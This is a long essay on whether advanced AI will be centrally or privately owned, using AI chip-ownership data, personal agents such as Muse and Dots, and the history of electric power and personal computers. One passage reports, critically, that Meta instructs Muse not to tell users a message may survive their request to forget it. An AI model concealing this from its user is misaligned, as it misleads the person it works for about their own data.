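# Central or distributed ownership of advanced AI, and what the history of technology suggests

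## What it means to own an AI system

Most people who use advanced artificial intelligence (AI) buy it as a service from a company that runs the system in a data centre and charges by the month or by the amount of use. People and firms could instead own the systems they use, as many own their computers and cars. Nobody knows which arrangement will prevail as AI takes on more work. Forecasters usually argue from older technologies, such as electric power, the personal computer and the automobile.

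Who owns AI systems matters for income, because if the systems do a growing share of paid work, some of the pay goes to their owners. Meta already plans for this with Muse, a personal assistant launched in September 2026. Most people will use Muse for free, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects to profit from a small fee on the transactions it carries out, as Fried (2026) reported in *Meta's new motto*.

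Ownership also matters for power, because an organisation that runs the assistants of millions of people decides what those assistants recommend, refuse and record. Zuckerberg, whose company could become such an organisation, warned in an August 2026 essay about the risks of a few companies, institutions or governments controlling advanced AI, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

A household that hands its correspondence and shopping to a service also becomes dependent on it, and has to cope when the service changes or stops. When OpenAI released a new agent in 2025, it gave users a few weeks' notice before shutting down the preview of its earlier agent, Operator, as ITPro reported in *Everything you need to know about OpenAI's new agent for ChatGPT*.

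### Weights, training, inference and agents

Current AI models consist of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for doing arithmetic with them. Training sets the weights. Computers run the model on enormous quantities of text and other data, measure how far its output is from the desired output, and adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error, repeating this many times. The resulting model can be stored as a file. Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in existence at a given time, takes a great many specialised chips and a great deal of money, but the developer pays for it only once per model.

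Inference is the use of the finished model. When someone sends a request, the chips use the model's weights to compute an answer piece by piece. Each answer takes chip time and electricity, so the cost of inference grows with use.

Anyone who has the file containing a model's weights and enough hardware can run the model. Developers of closed models keep this file private and give customers access only through a service, while developers of open-weight models publish it for anyone to download.

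An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks over many steps, using tools and accounts on someone's behalf. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) gives the example of an email from a colleague. A chatbot can help draft a reply, while an agent can in theory receive the message, work out what its user would want to say, and send the answer. The agent needs access to the mailbox and some stored knowledge of the user to do this, and both raise questions of ownership that a chatbot with no memory hardly raises.

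### Five things with five possible owners

"Owning AI" can refer to any of these:

- the chips, and the data centres that house and power them
- the model weights
- the running service, which loads the weights onto chips, takes in requests, and sets rules and prices
- the user's agent, with its memory, its permissions and the accounts it can reach
- shares in the company, which give their holders a claim on profits and usually a vote

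A model's weights, the chips it runs on and the service that offers it often belong to different parties. OpenAI and Anthropic own their models' weights but rent the vast majority of the chips that train and run them. According to *AI Chip Owners*, by the research group Epoch AI, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. The cloud companies also run services that offer OpenAI's and Anthropic's models alongside open-weight ones, so a service's operator need not own the weights of the models it offers.

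Legal title is a poor guide to ownership in a case like this. A better test is who has the power to decide matters that no contract settles. Economists call this power residual control rights and often define ownership by it. Suppose a subscription promises an assistant for a month but doesn't specify the model. The company then picks the model and can replace it when a cheaper one comes along. For an AI system, the four rights that matter most are the rights to switch it off, change it, read its records, and set its price.

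Under central ownership, a few organisations own and run the AI systems, hold those four rights, and sell access to everyone else. Under distributed ownership, many people and firms own the systems they use and hold the rights themselves. Law limits both kinds of owner. The four rights can also belong to different parties, so that one reads the records while another sets the price.

### What a subscriber controls

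Someone who pays OpenAI $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus might, in December 2026, set up one of its personal agents, which OpenAI calls Dots. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes typical errands, such as noticing an unexpected rise in an internet bill and looking for a better deal, or finding that a television bought some weeks ago now costs $300 less and, once the user approves, starting a refund request. Muse does similar work for Meta's users.

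The subscriber owns a phone or a laptop but uses it mainly to reach an assistant that runs elsewhere. Each Muse assistant has its own virtual machine, a walled-off portion of a larger computer that works like a separate one. Axios, in *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), described the arrangement as private to each person but running on Meta's infrastructure. Meta, in *Introducing Muse*, calls the machine a "dedicated computer in the cloud". The subscriber can use that computer but does not own it.

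Subscribers hold none of the model's weights. In November 2026 OpenAI began to route Dots' tasks to models that need less computing power than GPT-6 Astra, then its top model, and it released further models two weeks before the December expansion. According to OpenAI, one of these, GPT-6.2 Sol, costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Such savings let OpenAI offer Dots on the $20 plan, when users had previously needed the $100 plan. Subscribers benefited from the switch to other models, but OpenAI made that decision and they could not have prevented it.

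OpenAI also owns the service. It decides which plans and regions include Dots, and admits only users aged 18 and over, according to its *Getting started with your dot*. It also decides how much work a given fee buys. At the end of October 2026 it doubled one usage allowance on two of its Pro plans and cancelled a reduction it had already announced for another, according to its *ChatGPT release notes*. Those changes favoured customers, but OpenAI has the same right to make unfavourable ones.

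Subscribers have most say over the agent itself. A Dots user chooses which apps to connect and what the agent may do unprompted, and can pause it at any time. A Muse user can let the assistant read email but not send it, inspect a log of what it has done and plans to do, and disconnect a service. Muse asks before it sends an email or buys something. Both companies call this control. "You're always in control" is a heading in OpenAI's *Introducing dots*, and Meta uses almost the same words about Muse. The claim is fair if control means permissions, and these are important because they determine whether an agent may spend the user's money. But the company designs the settings and can change them, so they fall short of residual control. People who get a dot through work also depend on the administrator of their company's ChatGPT workspace, who can keep Dots switched off.

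The arrangement is less clear for memory. OpenAI warns in its help pages that disconnecting an app from ChatGPT stops future access through that account, but existing conversations, saved files and stored memories remain until the user deals with them separately. Deleted chats leave the company's systems within 30 days, with some exceptions, according to OpenAI's *Deleting your ChatGPT account*.

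Muse keeps a fuller record. *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (TIME, 2026) reports, based on the assistant's internal instructions, that every hour Muse updates a file on each user and files on the people the user mentions, including people who have never used Muse. The files cover friendships, disputes, unspoken goals, and the kinds of prompt the user responds to best. Meta did not dispute the findings. Users can open and export these files, which is more than most online services allow, and can tell Muse to forget something. However, the original message may survive the request, and Meta instructs Muse not to point this out, though an agent that worked only for its user would have no reason to conceal it.

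Meta may also use the conversations to train its models unless the user opts out. It says it keeps them away from its advertising systems. In September it promised a version for later in 2026 that encrypts the whole virtual machine with a key only the user holds, so Meta could not read the contents. That version was not yet available in early October. The key would give the user one of the four rights, the right to read the records. Meta could still withdraw Muse, change it or raise its price.

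A subscription does not include shares. A subscriber who bought some Meta stock would have a small claim on the company's profits but no more say over the assistant than before.

### The same errands on a desktop

Suppose a second person downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a desktop computer. One candidate is Meta's Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, which runs on the user's own device without remote data centres (The Irish Times, 2026). With suitable software, such a model can also act as an agent, reading mail and filling in forms.

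A person who runs an AI model on their own computer owns the machine, holds a copy of the weights and is the only user. Nobody else can switch the model off or replace it with a cheaper one. If a new version is worse, the old file still works. The owner can retrain the model on private documents, or delete its memory and know that no copy remains on a company's server. The owner pays for the hardware upfront and then for electricity, but has no subscription fee that a company could raise.

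Even so, the owner does not control everything. The owner did not train the model and could not afford to, and so depends on Meta or another developer to publish the next one. A licence may restrict what the owner does with the weights. Other companies still run the owner's mailbox and shop accounts, and they can refuse to deal with software agents. Open-weight models also trail the best closed ones. And the owner has to deal with things that a subscriber does not, such as security updates, backups and the consequences of a bad purchase. Muse's users get free cover for damaged or lost items on eligible purchases through Link, Stripe's payment service; someone with a home-made agent would have to arrange similar protection separately.

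In practice, distributed ownership of an AI system means owning the machine, a copy of the weights, the service and the agent. It has never included the means to train a frontier model, and few of its supporters propose that every household should have them.

### Who owns what at the end of 2026

Ownership is best measured at the chip layer, where it is concentrated in a few companies. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. By its estimates, Google held the most, largely because of chips it designed itself, and all Chinese companies combined held just over 5%, less than any one of the largest American owners.

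Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting each into the number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip, that would match its peak speed. The inputs are company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports, and the totals leave out smuggled chips. Outside investors jointly own some of the data centres counted as one company's. The percentages are therefore approximate, but these details are too small to explain the gap between 71% and 5%. For the question of distributed ownership, it matters more that the estimates cover only data-centre chips and exclude, for example, the graphics cards in gamers' desktops. The 71% is therefore the five companies' share of industrial capacity, and a poor guide to how much AI people could run at home.

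The use of AI chips is distributed differently from their ownership. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI capacity at the end of 2025 but owned hardly any of the chips it relied on. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the total. Much of the rest serves other cloud customers or goes into products such as advertising and search. The leading developers were expanding their share. Since September 2026, Epoch AI has tracked the users of chips separately from their owners (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

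The other layers have no comparable statistics. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their most capable models private, while anyone with enough storage can hold a copy of an open-weight model. Developers and cloud companies run most of the services that people pay for. Personal agents such as Dots and Muse run on the provider's machines, but users control the agents' permissions and have partial control over their memory. Shares in the five large chip owners trade on stock exchanges, so many savers own a small part of the industry through pension funds. OpenAI still has to raise money from investors to pay for its computing, and in early December 2026 it was struggling to reach a $20 billion funding target, as Forlini noted, citing the *Financial Times*.

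People who expect central ownership to last think a few organisations will own and run the most capable systems and sell their output to everyone else, much as electricity companies came to sell power. Those who expect distributed ownership think good models and the machines to run them will become cheap enough for people and firms to own, as happened with the personal computer. Others expect different layers of an AI system to have different owners. For example, freely published weights might run on rented chips, or millions of people might hold shares in a handful of central services.

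## The case for central ownership, and the precedent of electric power

The people who run the largest AI companies often describe their product as something the whole world will share. In 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the industry was "building a brain for the world". *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025), an economic study of central control, quotes this line at the start. At an infrastructure summit held by the investment company BlackRock, Altman compared intelligence to electricity and water and said people would buy it from OpenAI "on a meter", according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*. AI companies already do roughly this when they charge by the token, the small unit of text that a model reads or writes. Altman wants the price to fall until intelligence is "too cheap to meter", an energy industry slogan that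 he conceded did not quite come true there.

OpenAI would sell the metered intelligence, so the forecast also describes its business plan. Tom's Guide's *'People will buy intelligence from us on a meter'* reports that the forecast started an argument online, partly about who would control AI in such a world. But the economic case for central ownership doesn't depend on who makes it. Sharing a frontier model makes economic sense because the model costs a great deal to create, and the machine that runs it would stand idle most of the day if it served only one person.

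### Why sharing lowers the cost

The average cost of using a model once is

F/N + c

where F is the fixed cost of training, N is the number of times anyone uses the model over its life, and c is the cost of running it once. Suppose training costs $1 billion. If people use the model a million times, each use has to carry $1,000 of the training cost. If they use it a trillion times, each use carries a tenth of a cent. A developer with many customers can therefore spend far more on training than a developer with few, and still charge less.

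The running cost c also falls when many people share the machines, partly because of batching, which means processing many users' requests together on the same chips. A language model writes its answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory. Fetching the weights often takes longer than the arithmetic that follows, but the chip can fetch them once and apply them to many users' requests. Suppose fetching takes 20 milliseconds and the arithmetic for one user's token takes 1 millisecond. The chip would then need 210 milliseconds to give ten users a token each if it served them one after another, but 30 milliseconds if it served them together.

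Batching has limits, because each conversation takes up its own memory and a very large batch makes everyone wait longer. A person at a desktop computer usually has nobody to share a batch with, although someone running several agents at once can batch the agents' requests.

Sharing also reduces idle time. Engineers measure this with the load factor, a machine's average use divided by its peak use over the same period. Suppose ten users each need a machine for two hours a day and make 20 requests in that time. A machine costs $6 a day whether or not anyone uses it. If each user owns one, the ten machines cost $60 a day, each has a load factor of 8%, and a request costs 30 cents. If the users work at different hours, so that no more than two ever need a machine at once, two machines can do all the work for $12 a day. The load factor rises to 42%, and a request costs 6 cents. If batching also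 lets one machine serve two users at the same time, they need only one machine, and a request costs 3 cents.

Training comes on top of this. Suppose the model costs $10,000 to train and stays in use for 500 days, during which the ten users make 100,000 requests between them. These invented figures leave out electricity, but they separate the sources of the saving:

| Arrangement | Training, per request | Machines, per request | Total |
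|---|---|---|---|
| Each user trains a model and owns a machine | $1.00 | $0.30 | $1.30 |
| One model, ten privately owned machines | $0.10 | $0.30 | $0.40 |
| One model, two shared machines | $0.10 | $0.06 | $0.16 |
| One model, one shared machine with batching | $0.10 | $0.03 | $0.13 |

Most of the saving comes from sharing the model, and people can share a model without sharing a machine if its developer publishes the weights. High training costs are therefore a reason to expect few models, but they don't determine who will run them. The case for sharing machines is that they sit idle less and can process many users' requests in batches.

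The saving from pooling also depends on when people use the machines. If all ten users need a machine during the same two hours, they need ten machines unless they can batch their requests, and sharing doesn't reduce idle time. A user whose agents work day and night already keeps a machine busy and has little to gain from a pool. Real demand lies between these extremes. Many people use AI during office hours, but those hours fall at different times around the world, and agents can do some tasks at night.

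Pooling matters most for work that needs a lot of machinery for a short time. A frontier model may need many expensive chips at once to answer a hard question that a household asks twice a week. Hardly any household would buy those chips, but a household can afford to use them for a few seconds. Supporters of central ownership can fairly say that it lets people of modest means use the best models, while private ownership would limit them to models that run on machines they can afford.

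Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that central ownership can make coordination easier. One of their examples is a café chain, whose branches do better when their decisions fit together. Ten branches need ten lines of communication if each deals with a head office, but 90 if every branch deals directly with every other, counting each direction separately. A head office can also enforce a plan by shutting an uncooperative branch out of the whole network, whereas a branch can withhold only what it owns. In their model, central ownership does better when the gains from acting together are large and a branch can achieve little alone. The argument applies to AI that manages many connected activities, but has little force for tasks such as helping someone with a tax return.

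### When factories made their own electricity

Electric power is a natural precedent for central ownership because it began with many owners. Some of the first commercial plants that Thomas Edison's business installed were isolated plants, generators that one customer owned for its own use. One went into the steamship *Columbia* in 1880 and another to a New York firm, Hinds, Ketcham & Company, in January 1881, according to Samuel Insull's *The Progress of Economic Power Generation and Distribution* (1916). Insull became Edison's private secretary in 1881 and later ran the electricity company that served Chicago. Edison's Pearl Street station in New York, a central station that sold power to the surrounding district, opened in September 1882 with 59 customers, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *History and the Census*.

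For the next twenty years central stations competed poorly with isolated plants for large customers. Low-voltage direct current lost too much power in the wires to travel far, so a station could serve only its own neighbourhood. Most stations sold light, which people wanted in the evening, so their machinery stood idle for much of the day. In *Electric Light and Power*, Gould (1946) calculated from census returns that lighting still brought in about 85% of their revenue in 1902. Hotels, department stores and factories often needed boilers for winter heating anyway and could add a generator. *The Electric City* (Platt, 1991) describes how the central station's salesmen in Chicago sometimes had to offer such customers secret discounts to keep them from buying their own plants.

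Isolated plants remained American industry's main source of electricity between 1905 and 1915, according to Neufeld (1987), in *Price Discrimination and the Adoption of the Electricity Demand Charge*. Supporters of isolated plants and of central stations argued constantly in the engineering press. In 1907 H. S. Knowlton wrote in *Cassier's Magazine* that central-station men found it preposterous that businesses tolerated scores of small plants with "wretched load factors" and poor supervision. The passage, reproduced in Giberson's *The Central Station and the Isolated Plant*, also concedes that central stations had to pay for distribution, which limited how low they could profitably set their prices.

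Atack and Bateman's *Power in manufacturing* gives the capacity of factory motors from 1899 to 1962, separating motors run on purchased current from those run on current the factory generated. The percentages below come from its figures.

| Year | Share of factory electric motor capacity running on purchased power | Purchased power as a share of all factory power capacity | Motor capacity running on self-generated power (million horsepower) |
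|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | 37% | 2% | 0.3 |
| 1904 | 28% | 3% | 1.1 |
| 1909 | 36% | 9% | 2.9 |
| 1914 | 44% | 17% | 4.7 |
| 1919 | 57% | 32% | 6.6 |
| 1929 | 64% | 53% | 12.1 |
| 1939 | 64% | 58% | 16.0 |
| 1954 | 79% | 67% | 19.2 |
| 1962 | 83% | 70% | 21.1 |

The utilities' share of factory electricity fell before it rose, because when factories first took up electric motors in large numbers, around 1900, they mostly ran them on their own generators. Purchased power overtook self-generated power only between 1914 and 1919. Gould notes that the First World War helped, as some industries had trouble getting fuel and turned to the utilities. Purchased electricity took another ten years to reach half of all factory power, because in the early years most factories still drove their machines directly from steam engines or water wheels.

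Utilities won most of the growth in demand for electricity, and many small generating plants closed, but factories kept the generators that suited them and built more. The motor capacity that factories ran on their own electricity quadrupled between 1909 and 1929, and it was higher in every later year that Atack and Bateman list. Manufacturers still generated 11% to 13% of the electricity they used from 2006 to 2016, according to Daily Energy Insider's *Electricity demand declining in U.S. manufacturing, EIA says*. Almost all of it came from five groups of industries, including chemicals, where a plant can often generate power from heat or waste that it produces anyway. People who use electricity to forecast the future of computing often simplify this history. Rough Type's blog post *Power shift*, for example, states that most private generators shut down within 20 years of 1910, and predicts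 that information technology will be "next".

### Samuel Insull and the load factor

Insull took over the Chicago Edison Company in the early 1890s. At first the company could not undersell isolated plants, even with a larger, more efficient station. Insull found part of the solution on a visit to England in 1894, when he heard of a new meter that recorded a customer's highest rate of use as well as total use. Arthur Wright, who managed the electricity supply in the town of Brighton, had designed it.

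According to Platt, Insull learned from the meter why electricity differs from gas. A gas company can make gas all day and store it in tanks for the evening. An electricity company has to generate power at the moment customers use it, so it needs enough machinery for its busiest hour, which in Chicago fell on dark December evenings. It pays for that machinery all year. Interest on borrowed money made up about 70% of his company's expenses. A customer who used power at noon therefore cost the company little beyond the coal, because the generators were already there. AI providers have a similar problem because they must buy enough chips for the busiest hour and cannot compute most answers before the questions arrive.

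Insull looked for customers who would use power when others did not. Electric lifts were promising, although most station managers avoided them. A lift needs a lot of power for a few seconds and then none, so its load factor is very low. An owner generating power for one lift would have to buy a generator large enough for those few seconds. But hundreds of lifts rarely start together, so one station could serve them all with much less machinery. Insull's company supplied more than 400 in central Chicago by about 1900. A household that occasionally asks a frontier model a hard question has a similar pattern of demand.

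The street and elevated railways mattered even more. In 1902 they used over three times as much electricity as all of Insull's light and power customers, and they generated nearly all of it themselves. Insull offered one of them, the Lake Street Elevated, a price of less than 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, about a third of what other large customers usually paid, plus a yearly charge for its peak demand. In return the railway agreed to pay for a load factor of at least 35%, even if its actual load factor was lower. More railways followed, and by 1907 Insull's companies supplied about 30% of the power that Chicago's railways used, up from under 2% in 1902. The railways carried commuters and shoppers in the morning and at midday, when few people needed electric light. The company's load factor rose from 30% in 1898 to 40% in 1908, so its equipment produced about a third more electricity for its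 size.

Other companies pursued the same aim on a smaller scale. Gould recounts that some central stations tried out daytime service on Tuesdays, the traditional ironing day, to encourage households to buy electric irons.

Two technical changes made this strategy profitable. High-voltage alternating current could carry power long distances with small losses, and from 1897 machines called rotary converters turned it back into direct current for the old local networks. Insull could then close small stations, or turn them into substations, and generate power in a few large ones. He later called this "massing the production of energy" where it was cheap to make. By 1908 the company had 33 substations across Chicago.

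The other change was the steam turbine. Piston engines had grown so large that their vibration strained the buildings around them. A turbine spins instead of pounding, takes up less room, and costs less per unit of power as it gets larger. Insull persuaded General Electric to build a 5,000-kilowatt turbine, five times as powerful as the model it had offered, and installed it in 1903. By 1907 his company had 12,000-kilowatt turbines of the same size and cost as the first, and they burned about a third less coal for each unit of electricity. No single hotel or factory could have used the full output of such a machine. Large turbines therefore needed many customers, and the low prices they made possible attracted more.

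Chicago's records suggest that isolated plants lost their appeal quickly once the turbines were running. The city counted 121 new ones in 1900 and 107 in 1903, but only 36 in 1906 and 17 in 1910. The records leave out plants that closed, so the total in operation is unknown. Nationally, central stations' average revenue fell from 3.4 cents per kilowatt-hour generated in 1902 to 2.0 cents in 1917, by Gould's figures. Part of that fall occurred because a larger share of sales went to industry, which paid less than households.

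Insull restricted competition as well as lowering costs. Soon after taking over in Chicago, he asked General Electric, which held most of the important patents, not to sell generating equipment, particularly isolated plants, to anyone else in the county. General Electric's president agreed. Between 1892 and 1898 Insull's company also bought 15 other electricity businesses, mostly small ones, and often scrapped their machinery and connected their customers to its own lines. City politicians had created a 50-year franchise in the hope of selling it to Insull at a high price, but it was nearly worthless to anyone without access to the patented equipment, and his company then acquired it for a nominal sum. Platt concludes that the dominance of central stations was not inevitable and came from business decisions, public policy and consumers' choices.

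That conclusion is right about who owned the power stations, but it goes too far if it means small generators could have kept most of the market. Turbines and pooled demand produced large savings, which would have attracted factories whoever owned the stations. But the engineering did not require one company to control the equipment supply of a whole county.

### The demand charge

Wright's meter also made possible a new kind of electricity bill, the demand charge, which became widespread just as utilities were fighting hardest against isolated plants. Customers pay partly for the energy they use and partly for the highest rate at which they use it. Neufeld gives the example of a customer with a peak of 1 kilowatt who uses 300 kilowatt-hours in a month. At $2.50 per kilowatt of peak demand and 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the bill is $17.50, or 5.8 cents per kilowatt-hour. A customer with the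 same peak who uses only 50 kilowatt-hours pays $5, or 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

Economists had usually regarded the demand charge as a mistaken attempt to make customers pay for the machinery they required at the busiest hour. It does this badly because it depends on the size of a customer's own peak but not its timing. A bakery that uses most of its power at three in the morning pays the same demand charge as a shop with an equal peak at six in the evening, although the bakery uses machinery that would otherwise stand idle. Prices that varied with the time of day would have served this purpose better, and the industry knew about them. Insull took part in a debate over the two systems in 1898 and disclosed a financial interest in Wright's patents.

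Neufeld argues that the demand charge made sense as price discrimination, which means charging customers different prices according to what each is willing to pay. A customer with steady demand could make electricity cheaply by keeping a private generator in steady use. The demand charge gave that customer a low average price. A shop that needed light for two hours an evening could not make its own as cheaply, and it paid a higher average price. The utility did not have to work out which customers might leave, because the formula gave the largest discounts to those with the best alternative.

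The low price for steady customers is weak evidence by itself, since they were also cheaper to serve. In 1917 customers paid an average of 1.2 cents per kilowatt-hour for power and 5.5 cents for lighting. Industrial users often took power at high voltage and away from the evening peak, which explains some of the gap. The stronger evidence for Neufeld's reading is that the charge ignored the time of day and spread when factories had a real choice.

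If Neufeld is right, isolated plants benefited even customers who never built one, because a factory owner who could plausibly install a generator got a better price. The same could happen with AI. A large firm whose agents work around the clock can threaten to run an open-weight model on its own chips, which gives a provider reason to offer it a discount. A household that uses an assistant for a few minutes a day has less bargaining power, unless models that run on an ordinary computer are good enough for its needs. Privately owned AI could therefore limit what central providers charge even if most people kept buying from them.

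### From large stations to holding companies

Ownership of American electricity became much more concentrated than the engineering required. By the 1920s promoters were combining utilities across the country under holding companies, which own controlling shares in other companies. Lenders were reluctant to risk the cost of a large station on a single utility, but a holding company could spread that risk over many, as the University of Texas Energy Institute's *The History and Evolution of the U.S. Electricity Industry* explains. By 1930 Insull controlled businesses in 32 states, with more than $500 million in assets.

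At their peak in the late 1920s, the 16 largest holding companies controlled more than three-quarters of all electricity generation in the United States. Finance and weak regulation help explain why one group owned utilities in distant states. The economies of large stations cannot explain it, because a turbine in Chicago could not supply a factory a thousand miles away. State regulators could not oversee most of the holding companies' operations, which crossed state lines. Insull's companies collapsed in the Great Depression, and Congress passed a law in 1935 to regulate the holding companies.

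Five companies hold 71% of AI computing by Epoch AI's estimates, so it already has fewer large owners than electric power had under the holding companies. The AI figure is worldwide, while the holding companies' share covers a single country. Still, AI became highly concentrated within a few years without any government granting a monopoly.

### How AI differs from electricity

An electricity supplier needs wires to every customer, and a rival would have to lay a second set. American governments came to regard that as a waste of capital and let one company serve each area. AI services reach their customers over internet connections that most people already have. Someone who dislikes one assistant can quickly switch to another, although they may lose the information the first had stored about them. Central ownership of AI is therefore more likely to mean a handful of competing companies than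 a single local supplier.

Cheap delivery also helps the central provider. Knowlton saw that the cost of wires protected isolated plants, because a distant factory might be too expensive to connect. Sending text over the internet costs so little that distance gives hardly anyone a reason to run their own model. A slow or unreliable connection might still be a reason to do so, and some machines have to react too fast to wait for a reply from a data centre.

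Power companies with monopolies also had obligations. Most states set up commissions between 1907 and 1915 that controlled electricity prices, and utilities had to serve everyone in their area. Altman's version of the utility would charge by use but have no such obligations. Yet he has suggested that the government might end up as AI's "insurer of last resort", and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, spoke of a federal "backstop" for its data-centre investments. Both later retreated from the idea that the government should treat OpenAI as too big to fail, according to Gizmodo. If taxpayers did bear the risk, the case for public control of prices would be much stronger.

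The product also differs. For most industrial purposes, a factory's own power was as good as the utility's, so the utility had to compete on price. A model run at home usually gives worse answers than the best closed models. This difference strengthens the case for central ownership wherever quality matters, and weakens the comparison with isolated plants. But central providers could lose their advantage without any change in the cost of machines if open-weight models became good enough for the work people want done.

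Economies of scale may run out sooner in AI than they did in power generation. Larger turbines made cheaper electricity, and engineers kept building larger ones for decades. Data centres grow by adding more chips of the same kind. Once an operator has enough chips to hold a large model and enough customers to process their requests in full batches, doubling the number of chips does much less to lower the cost of each answer. Large buyers can still negotiate lower prices for chips and electricity and spread the cost of training over more customers. But if running costs stop falling at a moderate size, many firms could run AI services efficiently, as long as they could get the model weights.

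The utility owned the generators and wires, while factories and households owned the motors, lamps and appliances. Once each machine had its own motor, manufacturers could rearrange their factories, and they found that this freedom mattered more than cheaper power. They chose the layouts themselves, and the utility had no say in what they made.

An AI service takes over some of the work that customers used to do with their own equipment and staff, and can draft contracts, compare suppliers and recommend one. An electricity meter recorded only how much power a customer used, whereas an agent's provider may keep files on the customer's life, as Meta does with Muse. A company that owned most AI services would therefore have far more influence over its customers than Insull had over the owner of a Chicago lift. Central ownership of AI would be more like central electricity supply if providers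 sold only raw computing and customers owned the models and agents that used it.

Electricity did not stay centralised either. For most of the twentieth century, larger stations made cheaper power. This began to change in the 1970s, with higher fuel prices, new technology and laws that let independent producers sell electricity to the grid. As solar panels became cheaper, some customers began to generate part of their own supply, which threatens the utilities' traditional business, according to the University of Texas Energy Institute. Cities and customers' cooperatives also owned some power companies throughout this period.

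A household loses little by owning a few solar panels, because they work on a roof much as they do in a field and sunlight is free. An AI chip at home, by contrast, uses power that its owner has to buy, and it may sit idle for 22 hours a day. Most households with solar panels also stay connected to the grid and buy power from it after dark. In 2025 the Census Bureau began asking American households whether their homes have panels that generate electricity, and it planned to publish the first estimates in late 2026.

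## The case for distributed ownership, and the precedent of the personal computer

The personal computer is a more encouraging precedent than solar panels for people who expect AI to spread into private hands, because it could do a whole job without a central supplier. In the 1960s a computer filled a room, and most people who used one had no say over it. By the late 1980s millions of people had their own computers.

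Michael Ahn, who teaches public policy at the University of Massachusetts Boston, expects AI to follow the path of the personal computer. In *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC*, Ahn (2026) compares today's AI to the mainframe, a large computer that people shared through terminals that could do little on their own. Phones and laptops increasingly contain chips designed to run AI models, and small models keep improving. Ahn predicts that the AI that people use every day will increasingly run on these devices.

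Ahn still expects a few central developers, rather than people at home, to train large general-purpose models. Each owner would then adapt a copy, either by training it a little further on private examples or by having the device find relevant passages in the owner's documents and add them to each request. So Ahn's forecast is about who will own the machine, the running service and the agent.

### What an owner gains

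Privacy is the most familiar argument. A provider may promise not to read a customer's files, but the customer has to trust it to keep that promise and to keep thieves out. If the model runs on the customer's own machine, the provider never holds the files. Ahn describes this as bringing the AI to the data, and thinks it matters most in health care, education and public services. Alex Komoroske, who runs the software company Common Tools, worries about assistants that build up memories their users can't fully inspect. "A dossier is not for you; it is about you," Komoroske writes in the Cosmos Institute's *Why Centralized AI Is Not Our Inevitable Future*.

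A private machine has its own weaknesses. Someone can steal a laptop, and most households are worse at computer security than a large company. An agent that shops or books appointments also has to tell the shop or the clinic what its owner wants.

Ahn hardly discusses security of supply, though it may matter more to a business than privacy. Suppose an accounting firm spends $50,000 fitting its procedures to one provider's model. Several providers compete for the firm's business before it signs up, but afterwards its provider can charge up to about $50,000 extra before switching becomes worthwhile. A contract would only partly protect the firm. Providers have some reason for restraint, because a reputation for exploiting customers puts off new ones, but a firm with its own copy of the weights doesn't have to rely on that.

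Ahn also expects organisations to gain an advantage from models fitted to their own work. Central providers can offer some of this by letting customers adapt models and by storing information about each user. Owning the model is more useful when an organisation won't share the data needed to adapt it, or when a provider won't allow the change the organisation wants. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, Mark Zuckerberg complains that a rival's model refused to help with a school's letter to prospective parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. Someone who owned that model could train it not to refuse such requests, but could also remove refusals that protect other people.

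Ahn's argument about variety is less familiar. If every investment firm used the same "best" model, one flaw in it could lead them all to make the same mistake. Suppose ten firms each rely on a model with a 5% chance each year of making an error that ruins the firm. If they share one model, all ten fail together in 5% of years. If they use ten models whose errors are unrelated, at least one firm fails in about 40% of years, but the chance that all ten fail in the same year is about one in ten trillion. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but an economy copes much better with one failed firm than with ten at once.

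Separate ownership doesn't guarantee unrelated errors, however. Ten firms that download the same open-weight model and adapt it slightly will share most of its blind spots. This is likely under Ahn's own forecast, in which a few developers train the models that everyone adapts. Ten firms that subscribed to several different central services might make more varied errors. The variety probably depends more on how many developers train models independently than on how many people own copies.

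The argument that ownership encourages invention is stronger. A subscriber on a metered plan pays for each failed experiment and can try only what the provider permits, while someone who has already bought a machine can run it all night for the price of the electricity, without anyone's approval. *Disintermediation* (Langlois, 2021), a history of the personal computer and the internet, emphasises entrepreneurship and decentralised learning in both industries. Ahn expects personal AI to produce a similar burst of creativity.

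Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, draws a political argument from the same history in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026). He recalls the "hardware hackers" of 1970s California, who combined left-wing or anti-establishment politics with a love of technology. Many on the left hated computers, which they associated with IBM and the military, but the hackers thought computers could become tools of liberation if they were small and cheap enough. Barak writes that "no party should have a monopoly on intelligence" and wants AI to be similarly decentralised, mainly because of the danger of concentrated power.

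### Meta's personal superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg, the most prominent advocate of personal AI, runs Meta, one of the largest central providers. In July 2025 he published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, promising everyone an assistant with superhuman ability that would help them pursue their own goals. He contrasted this with the aims of unnamed competitors who, he said, want to automate all valuable work centrally and leave humanity to live "on a dole of its output".

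By "personal AI", Ahn means AI that runs on a person's own device, while Zuckerberg means AI that serves a person's own goals. Zuckerberg doesn't explain in his letter who would run it, beyond remarking that Meta has the resources to build "the massive infrastructure required". Meta expected to spend between $130 billion and $145 billion on capital investment in 2026, according to PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*.

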